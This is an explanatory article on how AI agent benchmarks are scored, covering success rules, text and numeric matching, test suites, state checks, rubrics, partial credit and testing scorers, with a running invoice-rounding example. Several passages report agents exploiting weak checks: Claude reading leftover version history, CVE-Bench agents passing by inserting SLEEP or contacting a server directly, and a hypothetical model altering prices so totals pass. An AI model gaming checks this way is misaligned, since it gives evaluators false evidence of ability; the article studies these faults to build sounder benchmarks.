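# Scoring AI evaluations: success rules, ambiguous outcomes, review and versioning

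## How an attempt becomes a published score

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system tasks and measures how well it does them. For earlier language models, this mostly meant checking answers to questions against the correct answers. Many evaluations now use agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a shell (a program that takes typed commands). The public usually sees one number per model and benchmark, such as 72%, called the headline figure. That number summarizes hundreds of separate decisions by a scorer about whether a piece of work succeeded. The scorer may be a program, a person, a language model (a "model grader") or a mixture of these, and the term includes all its rules and settings.

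Developers look at these figures when they decide whether to release a model, and businesses when they decide which model to buy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports, alongside the developers, deployers and outside evaluators who run the tests. Regulators depend on the figures too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. Forecasters extend past trends in the figures, often in the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which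 evaluators predict that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### From the instructions to the headline figure

Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug in a web shop's program and report the cause. Invoice totals are sometimes one cent off because the program rounds each line before adding the lines up, when it should round only the sum. The model finds the bug, repairs the code and explains the cause correctly. Any programmer would pass this work, but the published record may still show a fail, for a reason that can arise at almost any stage of the process.

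The fault can lie in the instructions. Suppose the task's author wrote a scorer that looks for the explanation in a file called cause.txt, but forgot to mention the file to the model. The model gives its explanation in its closing message, so the scorer finds no file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes the same fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests expect it in a particular location. The guide also gives an example from METR, the research organisation behind the time horizon. Several of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a stated threshold, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

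The next step is the attempt, one run of the model on the task from the instructions to the final answer or final state. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts, runs the attempt inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. If the shop's test suite briefly needs more memory than the container allows, the system may shut the container down before the model has saved its repair. Anthropic engineers ran into this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They tried six resource settings, from strict limits to none, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and success rates rose as the limits loosened. The connection to the model can also break. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that some of the commercial providers it used to run open models returned empty or cut-off responses.

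While the attempt runs, the harness records what the model saw, wrote and did. This transcript is separate evidence from the final state of the model's environment. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight. That statement is in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The invoice task needs both kinds of evidence, because the repair is in the code and the explanation may be only in the transcript. A harness that keeps only the last thousand characters of a long closing message can lose the explanation.

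The scorer then has to find the answer in this material. *Custom Scorers*, part of the documentation for the common open-source evaluation package LM Evaluation Harness, divides the work into four steps: filter the model's output, score what remains against a reference, reduce repeated runs of a task to one value, and aggregate over tasks. Filtering often means searching for a fixed pattern. If the pattern is a line that begins "Cause:" and the model wrote "Root cause:", the search finds nothing. The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, counts a missing pattern as a wrong answer. This is reasonable if the instructions specified the format, since following them is part of the task, but hard to defend otherwise.

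The scorer then runs tests on the code and compares the model's explanation with a reference sentence. A strict text comparison would reject "each line gets rounded before the sum" because the reference reads "premature rounding of line totals". Strict matching causes the same problem with numbers. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results, the grading penalised 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, according to Anthropic. The evaluator must also decide whether both checks have to succeed or whether each earns points towards a threshold. A correct repair with a clumsy explanation would fail under the first rule but could pass under the second.

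Because models behave differently from run to run, evaluators usually run several attempts at each task. Suppose the model gets three tries at the invoice bug and two pass. Its mean score is two thirds. It scores 1 under pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts, and 0 under pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. These scores can differ widely even for a fairly dependable agent, since one that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of three successes in a row.

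The last step is to average over tasks, and the evaluator chooses what to divide by. UK AISI gives an example with four attempts, of which one is right, one is wrong, one ends in an error, and one gets an unreadable verdict from a model grader. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the error happened while the model was still working, and the evaluator has set Inspect to score unfinished work, that attempt can count as wrong, which lowers accuracy to 1/3. Whole tasks can also be left out. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of what Epoch AI calls infrastructure challenges.

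NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on similar tasks in general. An average score can estimate either, but the estimate of general performance is more uncertain because the set is only a sample. Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model and got averages from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions. With so few questions, chance alone could explain the spread.

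### Validity and reliability

A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A scorer is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it judges the same attempt again.

A scorer can be reliable without being valid. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. In it, an agent collects trade records from a deliberately faulty data service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. The scorer was a fixed program with a 100-point scheme, so it gave identical work identical marks. But it never compared the records with the true ones. It checked, for instance, whether the number of lines matched the number the agent had reported. When the researchers submitted invented records with consistent paperwork, they scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy paperwork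 scored 0.648.

In the reverse case, the headline figure is valid although the scorer is unreliable. Suppose a model grader judges the sentence about rounding, which is slightly vague, and passes it on one reading but fails it on the next. If such errors go one way as often as the other, the average over several hundred attempts will be close to the truth. But a shop owner who wants to know whether this particular explanation is right learns little from a single verdict that may change on the next reading. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore ask benchmark builders for evidence of a model grader's accuracy and self-consistency.

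(Agent researchers also use "reliability" for how steadily an agent succeeds. That is a different property: a reliable scorer will record every failure of an erratic agent.)

Zhu and colleagues split validity into two conditions. Outcome validity holds when a pass means that the agent did the task and a fail means that it did not. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Outcome validity depends on the scorer, which can pass an attempt that did not do the task (a false pass) or fail one that did (a false fail). The missing cause.txt produced a false fail. A repair that corrects only the few invoices in the test suite would produce a false pass.

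When the container ran out of memory, the bug really was still in the code, so the scorer's fail was correct. But task validity had failed, because the result gave no evidence of whether the model could fix bugs. Task validity can also fail in the model's favour. Anthropic noticed in some internal evaluations that Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left over from previous attempts. If the invoice repair were in such a history, the model could copy it and correctly receive a pass, but that pass would not be evidence of debugging skill.

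Both faults are common. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write correct code for graphics chips, weak checks inflated the success rate by 31 percentage points. The airline part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. Errors of this kind can be larger than the differences between competing models, though these figures date from 2025 and some of the benchmarks have changed since.

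### The scorer and the harness

A new harness can change a model's result as easily as a new scorer can, and readers often cannot tell which one changed, partly because "harness" has more than one meaning. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as what controls what the model sees, how its actions run and when the attempt ends. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, state explicitly that the criteria for success lie outside the harness. But Anthropic's guide distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which includes the grading, from an "agent harness", which does not. LM Evaluation Harness also contains scorers. Many authors use "scaffold" for the harness in the narrow sense, which excludes grading.

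Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moves the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness. These SWE-bench Pro scores come from a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment.

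Their thesis does not hold everywhere. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harness settings for three models on long AI research tasks. Each model's best result out of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between settings, and the ranking of the models never changed. Averages over the three attempts differed by up to 0.055. The size of the effect seems to depend on the benchmark and on the pairing of model and harness. *When Agents Fail* also found this in a much larger comparison of some 52,000 attempts, in which no harness came first for every model and every benchmark.

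When an evaluator changes the scoring and the scaffold at the same time, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the new score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. After an Anthropic researcher found rigid number-matching and other faults, the company corrected the bugs and moved to a less restrictive scaffold, and the same model scored 95%. The published account doesn't show how many of the 53 points came from the scoring and how many from the scaffold.

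ComtradeBench separates the effects of the scaffold and the scorer. It writes a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer. A leaderboard fixes c and j, varies m, and presents the result as a property of m. In the original set-up, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which was most of the work the benchmark claimed to test. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Changing only the scorer, so that it checked the records against the truth, left every model tied. Changing only the scaffold, so that the models did this work themselves, left their real failures badly graded. Eight models spread out only when both were changed, with scores from 0.974 down to zero.

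The International Network recommends always using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model in a comparison. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

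## Writing the rule for success

The best place to start when writing success criteria is the text that the model will receive. The writer goes through it sentence by sentence and lists each requirement next to the check that will test for it. A model that does everything the instructions ask can still fail if a check tests for something they don't mention, and a model can pass without meeting a requirement if no check tests for it.

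*AgentOccam* (2024), a paper about a web agent, gives an example of a scorer checking for something the task didn't request. The example comes from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use working copies of a web shop, a forum and other sites. One group of tasks asks the agent to draft an email to the shop owner through the contact form, without saying whether to send it. The scorer checks for an unsent email, so an agent that also presses "send" can fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which presents XLANG Lab's benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, describes the opposite problem, in which the scorer doesn't check something the task requested. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scorer checks only the places along the way, a driving route also earns the points.

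If a check tests for something the instructions don't request, the author can drop the check or add the requirement to the instructions. The software company ServiceNow, which maintains a repaired version of WebArena, added requirements. According to its *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the instructions now include the expected answer format. When the instructions specify a format, Zhu and colleagues count a missed format as a true failure. The additions must not give away the solution, though. If the instructions for the invoice task mention that the shop rounds too early, the model no longer has to diagnose the error.

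Authors are poor judges of their own wording because they know what they meant. For OSWorld 2.0, two people other than the author completed each task and checked whether the scoring captured the intended result. Several leading agents then attempted the task, and some found solutions the author had not expected. XLANG Lab removed tasks that stayed ambiguous.

### Matching text

The simplest check compares the model's answer with a reference text. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that uses the same scoring as WebArena, describes WebArena's three ways of doing this. "Exact match" requires the two texts to be identical. "Must include" requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer. "Fuzzy match" uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about a computer-use agent, counts 176 must-include tasks and 45 exact-match tasks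 in WebArena.

Wrong answers can easily satisfy a must-include check. Suppose a task asks which of four suppliers raised its prices, and the reference is "Nordland". An agent that lists all four suppliers passes, and so does one that answers "every supplier except Nordland". Zhu and colleagues tested listing on τ-bench with an agent that returned the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks, only 2 points more than an agent that returned empty responses. On the retail tasks, the difference was 3.6 points.

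Short references also produce accidental matches, since "100" contains "10". *TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, matches whole words to prevent this. Its scorer can also require that certain strings be absent, which lets an author exclude the three wrong suppliers by name. This rejects an answer that lists every supplier but still accepts "every supplier except Nordland". It is safer to ask for only the supplier's name in a separate field and compare the whole field.

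Exact matching has the opposite weakness, in that it can fail correct answers. *AgentOccam* reports that WebArena marked agents wrong for giving a fuller answer than the reference. On some tasks an agent could fail for correcting a typo. TimeWarp's scorer avoids some of these false fails by ignoring capitalization, accents, extra spaces and formatting marks when it compares answers.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such errors occur in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as fails. Two language models labelled each attempt, and people reviewed every disagreement and a sample of the agreements. The researchers judged 15.3% of the fails to be wrong. The agent had done the task in 10.7% of the 150 attempts, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. WebArena had the highest share of false fails, 5 out of 23. In one of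 them, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. With only 23 attempts, WebArena's true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 42%. The sample contained no passes, so it gives no estimate of false passes.

Two teams have repaired WebArena's text checks in opposite ways. The developers of Surfer 2 had five copies of a language model, GPT-4.1, do the comparison and vote on each answer. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* removed language models from the scoring. The agent fills in a structured record with the type of work it did, a status code and any data it found. The scorer converts each value to a standard form for its type, so that "Jan" becomes "january", and then requires an exact match. In the original benchmark, an agent could pass some tasks that asked for data by opening the right page without reading the data. Such an agent now fails because it has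 to declare whether it retrieved something or only navigated.

ServiceNow's version is based on a review of all 812 tasks, and *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false fails, measured on a single baseline agent. Voting models handle unexpected wording better, but they make their own errors and can give different verdicts on the same answer.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) offers a sensible standard for how lenient a text check should be. Its reviewers changed a fail to a pass only if the agent had demonstrably met the task's requirements and the scorer had rejected it over something like formatting or an overly strict match. They left incomplete answers as fails, along with actions that an agent announced but never carried out.

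### Comparing numbers and formulas

A numeric check converts the answer to a number before comparing it, and this conversion can cause scoring errors. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains that the Inspect software strips currency symbols and thousands separators but leaves the percent sign, because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6. If the shop asks what percentage of its invoices was wrong and the reference answer is 60, the correct answer "60%" fails. If Inspect stripped the sign, the answer "0.6%" would pass against a reference of 0.6, although it is a hundred times too small. UK AISI suggests listing both "60" and "60%" as accepted answers. The evaluation's author can also avoid the ambiguity by asking for a percentage in the instructions and giving an example of the format.

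Rounding needs the same care. TimeWarp's scorer parses "thirteen" and "57.7 million" as numbers but requires exact equality unless the task specifies a tolerance. Exact equality is too strict when correct methods give slightly different decimals, as in the CORE-Bench case of 96.12. A generous tolerance can be worse. If the invoice check allowed a 1% error, a €200 invoice could be off by €2, 200 times the size of the bug, and still pass.

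An agent can also easily match a very simple number by luck. Some τ-bench tasks required only a text such as "4", which a random reply could contain. Asking a question with a more specific answer prevents this.

Formulas need a symbolic comparison, since (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are the same expression in different forms. Inspect's mathematics scorer extracts the final answer, parses it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. It marks an answer wrong if parsing takes longer than a fixed number of seconds. The limit is measured in real time, so a correct answer can fail because the computer is busy. If the task is to simplify an expression, the scorer also has to check the form of the answer, because a model could return the original expression, which is equivalent to the correct answer.

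### Running tests on code

Evaluators usually score a model's program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the correct output. The model normally doesn't see these tests. Passing them shows only that the program works on those inputs.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a wrong repair that passed its test. A curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python charting package, failed when data points had missing values. The correct repair drops any point that lacks either its x or its y. One agent instead removed missing values from the x and y columns separately. If a point lacks only its x, the columns end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error. But the test used points that lacked both values, so the columns stayed the same length and the repair passed. On SWE-bench Verified, agents could pass about 5% of tasks without resolving the reported problem.

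More test inputs don't help if the correct output hardly depends on them. KernelBench ran its tests on random numbers, and some of its tasks were to compute the average of a softmax, a function that turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers with a sum of 1. Their average is always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/n passes every time. In the invoice task, the faulty program and the repaired one likewise give the same total on an invoice with one line. They differ on an invoice with two lines of €1.004 after tax, because rounding each line first gives €2.00, while rounding the sum gives €2.01. A good test set contains many invoices on which the two programs differ.

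Tests produce false fails when they depend on something the instructions left out. Suppose a hidden test calls a function named compute_total, but the instructions never mention that name and the model puts its repair in a function named invoice_sum. The test stops with an error, so the correct repair is scored as a fail. The task author can prevent this by naming the function in the instructions or by running the test through a part of the program that already exists.

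Some questions also have more than one correct output. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, includes a request for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a reasonable query could return both or only one. The author has to either specify how to handle ties, remove them from the data, or accept both results.

Zhu and colleagues recommend human review of the tests and a measure of coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. For larger products, they also recommend end-to-end tests, which operate the software as a user would. These end-to-end tests need protection against chance failures. For example, SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, uses fixed time limits in its tests, so a slow computer can change the result.

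### Comparing the final state of a system

When the task is to change something, such as an order or a document, the scorer can inspect it after the attempt. WebArena, for example, compares selected elements of the final web page with their expected values. The main advantage of this method is that the score doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done.

A scorer that inspects only the expected change misses any other damage. If an agent cancels the right order and three others, a check on the right order still passes it. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in both WebArena and the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab added separate checks for side effects to part of OSWorld 2.0, and these checks caught an agent that uploaded a software project correctly but also published a secret access key. An evaluation author can guard against missed damage by comparing the whole system before and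 after the attempt and allowing only the changes the task requires.

False fails arise when a task has several valid end states and the task's author thought of only one. Dong and colleagues found 8 false fails among 57 recorded fails on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. They found none among 24 on WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in office software. Correct work can probably vary less in such records, but 24 fails are too few to confirm this.

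A state check can also break when something it depends on changes. The original OSWorld relied on live websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own copies of 31 web services.

ServiceNow's scorer avoids page elements and instead reads the requests that the browser sent to the website. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* describes these requests as resilient to changes in page design and usable long after the attempt. But a browser request shows only one route to the result, and a scorer should test the route only if the instructions prescribe one. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that works through the websites' programming interfaces. Baya can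 create the forum post that a task asks for without sending the browser request that the scorer looks for. Its developers kept ServiceNow's corrected instructions but went back to WebArena's older outcome checks where they could.

### Rubrics with weighted items

Long tasks often need many checks of different kinds. A rubric lists them and gives each a number of points. OSWorld 2.0 averages 27.25 such checkpoints per task. In one task, the agent files an expense claim and has to follow the company's guide, find the right amount among several receipts, react to an email that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The scorer applies all checkpoints to the final state, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the score. Programs run most of the checks, and model graders decide 11.53% of the points.

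With a pass mark below 100%, easy items can make up for a fatal error. Suppose a rubric for the expense claim has twenty equal items and a pass mark of 90%. A claim that gets only the amount wrong scores 95% and passes. The author can prevent this by requiring the correct amount for a pass, whatever the total score.

Rubrics fail good work when they require something the task didn't ask for, such as a particular file name, or when several items deduct points for the same mistake. For example, an agent that picks the wrong currency might lose points for the amount, the total and the summary. XLANG Lab had its reviewers check that the weights were balanced and that points corresponded to real progress.

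### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues used faults like these to write a checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. They started with 78 benchmarks that major AI developers had used, or that had won academic awards, between January 2024 and March 2025, and narrowed them to 17 widely used agent benchmarks. The checklist draws on good practices and known errors in those 17, advice from fields such as software testing, and the team's own experience.

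UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* contains 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. The outcome items depend on the type of check. A benchmark that matches text has to handle negation and answers that list every option, while one that inspects a final state has to include all valid end states. The task items include checks for data left over from earlier attempts and whether each task is solvable. The reporting items include confidence intervals, known flaws and the score of an agent that does nothing.

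The researchers applied the checklist to ten of the 17 benchmarks and gave each benchmark a point for every item it satisfied. Besides the validity flaws, they found gaps in the reporting of all ten and no acknowledgment of design weaknesses in eight.

On WebArena, they estimate that grading errors raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model grader passed it. On tasks with no achievable answer, the grader accepted an empty reply. Dong and colleagues also found false fails, so WebArena's errors can raise or lower a score, and nobody can correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

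CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in web applications, shows how the checklist can help during development. In one kind of attack, the attacker slips a command into a database query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and works out the contents from the response times. The scorer looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, but the word can appear there without the database executing it. Agents could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5%.

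In another kind of attack, the agent must trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether something had contacted the server. The researchers became suspicious when agents passed every time in trial runs, and they found that an agent could contact the server directly, without tricking the application. Blocking that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, they report, the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

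That result is strong, but the case was favourable because Zhu had also led the work on CVE-Bench. The checklist is more useful for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks, partly because it leaves room for judgement. The paper's main text criticises WebArena for using a model grader without validating it, but the item-by-item assessment awards the point because WebArena's creators had measured the grader's accuracy. The total score also gives a missing confidence interval the same weight as a scorer that passes empty answers.

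### Pass or fail, or partial credit

Evaluators who check many things per task must decide whether to give credit for unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0 publishes two numbers, and *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas for them. Each of N tasks gets a score s between 0 and 1.

- Partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N
- Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The checkpoints carry different weights, as Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* notes, so s depends on which checkpoints the agent meets as well as how many.

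The partial score can't be lower than the binary score, because a completed task adds the same amount to both, but otherwise neither score can be worked out from the other. An agent that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50 on both. An agent that gets halfway through every task has a partial score of 50 and a binary score of 0. Small error rates at each checkpoint can also lower the binary score much more than the partial score. Suppose every task has 27 equal checkpoints and an agent meets each with a probability of 97%, independently of the others. Its partial score is about 97 and its binary score about 44.

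XLANG Lab argues for partial credit because a pass-or-fail rule gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and one that misses only a last verification step. Pass-or-fail results also bunch near zero when tasks are very hard. In one table in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, which hosts an OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, three model settings each pass 5 of 108 tasks (4.6%), but their partial scores range from 14.2% to 20.3%. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a page that tracks published results, ranks systems by partial score because of this bunching.

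The case for pass-or-fail scoring is that the user usually needs the finished work. An expense claim with the wrong amount is useless even if every other field is right. XLANG Lab uses binary completion as its primary measure. In its tests, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed clearly fewer tasks. None of the models it plotted completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

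The order of newer systems also depends on the measure, as these results show. The Snorkel AI figures are from August 2026.

| System and setting | Binary | Partial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max effort | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max effort | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh effort | 33.33% | 73.11% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max effort | 18.2% | 48.9% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
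| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |

Readers can easily compare a binary score with a partial one by mistake, because Epoch AI's chart shows binary scores while the score column at Steel.dev shows partial ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has a binary score of 41.7%, slightly below the 44.33% for Opus 5. Steel.dev lists Fable at 77.9%, which would look like a huge advance if compared with Opus 5's binary score. Even the binary scores don't show which model is better, because Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for the Fable run.

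OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a new frontier in computer use. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on a subset of the benchmark that works offline. According to *RSIAgent*, that subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on all 108, but from an earlier release and with shell commands as well as mouse and keyboard.

A figure labelled "accuracy" may include partial credit. In UK AISI's Inspect, an evaluator can allow a model grader to mark an answer partly correct, and the accuracy metric counts that answer as half by default. An accuracy of 50% could therefore mean that half the answers were correct or that all of them were partly correct. Evaluators can publish both a completion rate and a partial-credit score from the same attempts with almost no extra work. The completion rate is the better headline figure if readers want to know whether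 they can hand the work over. Partial credit suits developers who need to see progress on tasks that no model can finish yet.

### The invoice rule, before and after

A hurried author might give the model these instructions: "Some invoice totals are one cent off. Fix the bug and report the cause." The rule for success might be: "The attempt passes if the shop's tests succeed and cause.txt contains the word 'rounding'."

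This rule can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. It passes a repair that works only for the invoices in the shop's tests. It also accepts the explanation "This has nothing to do with rounding; the tax rate is wrong", which contains the required word. But it rejects "the program cuts each line to whole cents before adding them up", which is correct but lacks that word, and it rejects any explanation written outside cause.txt. If the model changes the prices in the shop until the totals come out right, the checks may not detect it.

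The repair starts with the instructions:

> Some invoice totals in our shop are one cent off. The file correct_totals.csv lists the right totals for twenty invoices. Repair the program so that the function invoice_total returns the right total for any invoice. Leave stored invoices and prices as they are, and keep the rest of the shop working. Write the cause of the error in one or two sentences in cause.txt, in the main folder.

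The twenty examples let the model work out what a correct total is without revealing the bug. Each requirement now has its check.

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| invoice_total returns the right total for any invoice | Hidden tests call the function on 500 new invoices. On at least half of them, rounding each line gives a different total from rounding only the sum. Every result must be right to the cent. No sum ends in exactly half a cent, because the instructions don't settle how to round it. |
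| Stored invoices and prices stay as they are | The scorer compares both with a copy from before the attempt. Any difference is a fail. |
| The rest of the shop keeps working | The shop's own tests succeed when the scorer runs them from a clean copy. The author has first removed any that expect the old, wrong totals. |
| cause.txt gives the cause | A grader answers one question: does the text identify the rounding of individual lines before the addition as the cause? Any wording will do, but a list of possible causes fails. |

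The attempt passes only if all four checks succeed, because each one tests something the instructions required. The evaluator also publishes the result of each check, so readers can distinguish a model that repaired the program but misdiagnosed the bug from one that repaired nothing.

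## Testing the scorer before it is used

Authors rarely find every mistake in a scoring rule by rereading it. Before they evaluate any model, they can find more by running the scorer on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. They can write these attempts by hand or derive them from a correct solution. A small set for the invoice task could look like this.

| Test attempt | Correct verdict |
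|---|---|
| The author's own repair and explanation | Pass |
| A repair that keeps exact fractions until the end, with the explanation "the program cuts each line to whole cents before adding them up" | Pass |
| The shop exactly as the model received it | Fail |
| A function that copies the twenty known totals from correct_totals.csv and calculates all others the old way, with a correct explanation | Fail |
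| A correct repair with the explanation "the tax rate is wrong" | Fail |
| A correct repair that also changes a stored invoice | Fail |

A wrong verdict can come from a fault in the scorer or in the test attempt, and someone has to find out which. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for several agent benchmarks. They were studying how well language models write scorers and needed trustworthy verdicts for comparison, so they first tested the benchmarks' official scorers. They examined every unexpected verdict by hand instead of just dropping the attempt.

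### A reference solution must pass

A reference solution is one that the task's author supplies as correct. If the scorer rejects it, the environment may be broken, the time or memory limits may be too tight, or a check may contradict the instructions. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, and in some cases that approach was the reference solution. Nine tasks relied on external resources that had changed since the team built the benchmark. A reference solution that passes at release can therefore fail a few months later, so evaluators should rerun it before each evaluation.

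Evaluators should also test the scorer on their own machines. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference scripts of Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 of 66 tasks failed and 10 more gave no verdict. One environment did not build. The researchers attributed these failures to their own set-up and excluded the tasks. Without this test, they could have mistaken the failures for weaknesses of a model.

The test is especially useful when a language model has written the scorer, because such scorers tend to be too strict. Scorers generated with Zhang and colleagues' best method accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

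A reference solution that passes may still be wrong. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the reference is a list of actions, and the scorer replays them to work out what the database should contain at the end. The reference therefore passes even if it breaks the company's rules. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks that an agent failed if it followed the company's policy. In a retail task, the reference exchanged a product for the identical product, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the reference gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking.

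Only a review of the content finds such errors. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional customers, researchers replayed the reference solutions automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The review found 101 tasks that needed correction.

Numeric tolerances can hide a similar fault. If the instructions prescribe a simple approximation but the reference uses a more exact method, the reference can easily meet a tight tolerance that nobody can meet by following the instructions. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which coding agents rebuild old software, describes a further test for this, called an achievability probe. The researchers solved every case the way the instructions told the agent to, recorded the error, and found thresholds that this method could not meet. In total they found 28 faults in their scorers,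 of which 24 produced false fails and two produced false passes. They had first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Correct solutions of a different form must pass

A scorer that accepts only exact copies of the reference also passes the reference test. To detect this flaw, the author needs to test the scorer on correct solutions that differ from the reference. In one τ-bench task that Cuadron and colleagues repaired, an agent could correctly book a flight with either no bags or three free ones, but the reference allowed only the booking without bags.

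Programs can generate some of these variants. Zhang and colleagues added harmless steps, such as an extra database look-up, to the reference solutions of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The scorer accepted them all, but this is weak evidence because each variant follows the same route as the reference. This test wouldn't have revealed the problem with the free bags.

People or models that solve the task without seeing the reference produce more varied solutions. In the software study, the researchers investigated the benchmark whenever several separately written programs agreed with each other but not with the reference. These investigations exposed quantities that the instructions had left undefined. But models can share a misreading, so their agreement is a reason to recheck the task and doesn't prove the reference wrong.

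An author who revises a scorer after studying real attempts shouldn't publish scores for those same attempts. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming work on a networked game, revised its tests and instructions after inspecting failures in preliminary runs. It then froze the tests, had all eleven agent configurations attempt all 110 tasks again, and scored only the new attempts. The same configurations took part in both rounds, so the tests may still suit them better than they would suit a new model.

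### An agent that does nothing must fail

One way to test a scorer is to run it on an agent that makes no changes and returns an empty response. This takes almost no compute and finds scorers that accept the starting state of a task as a success. In the best-known result, such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench.

In these tasks, the agent plays an airline employee. It receives the airline's rules and tools for looking up and changing bookings, and talks to a customer played by a language model. After the conversation, the scorer compares the booking database with the state that the reference actions produce. On some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required information.

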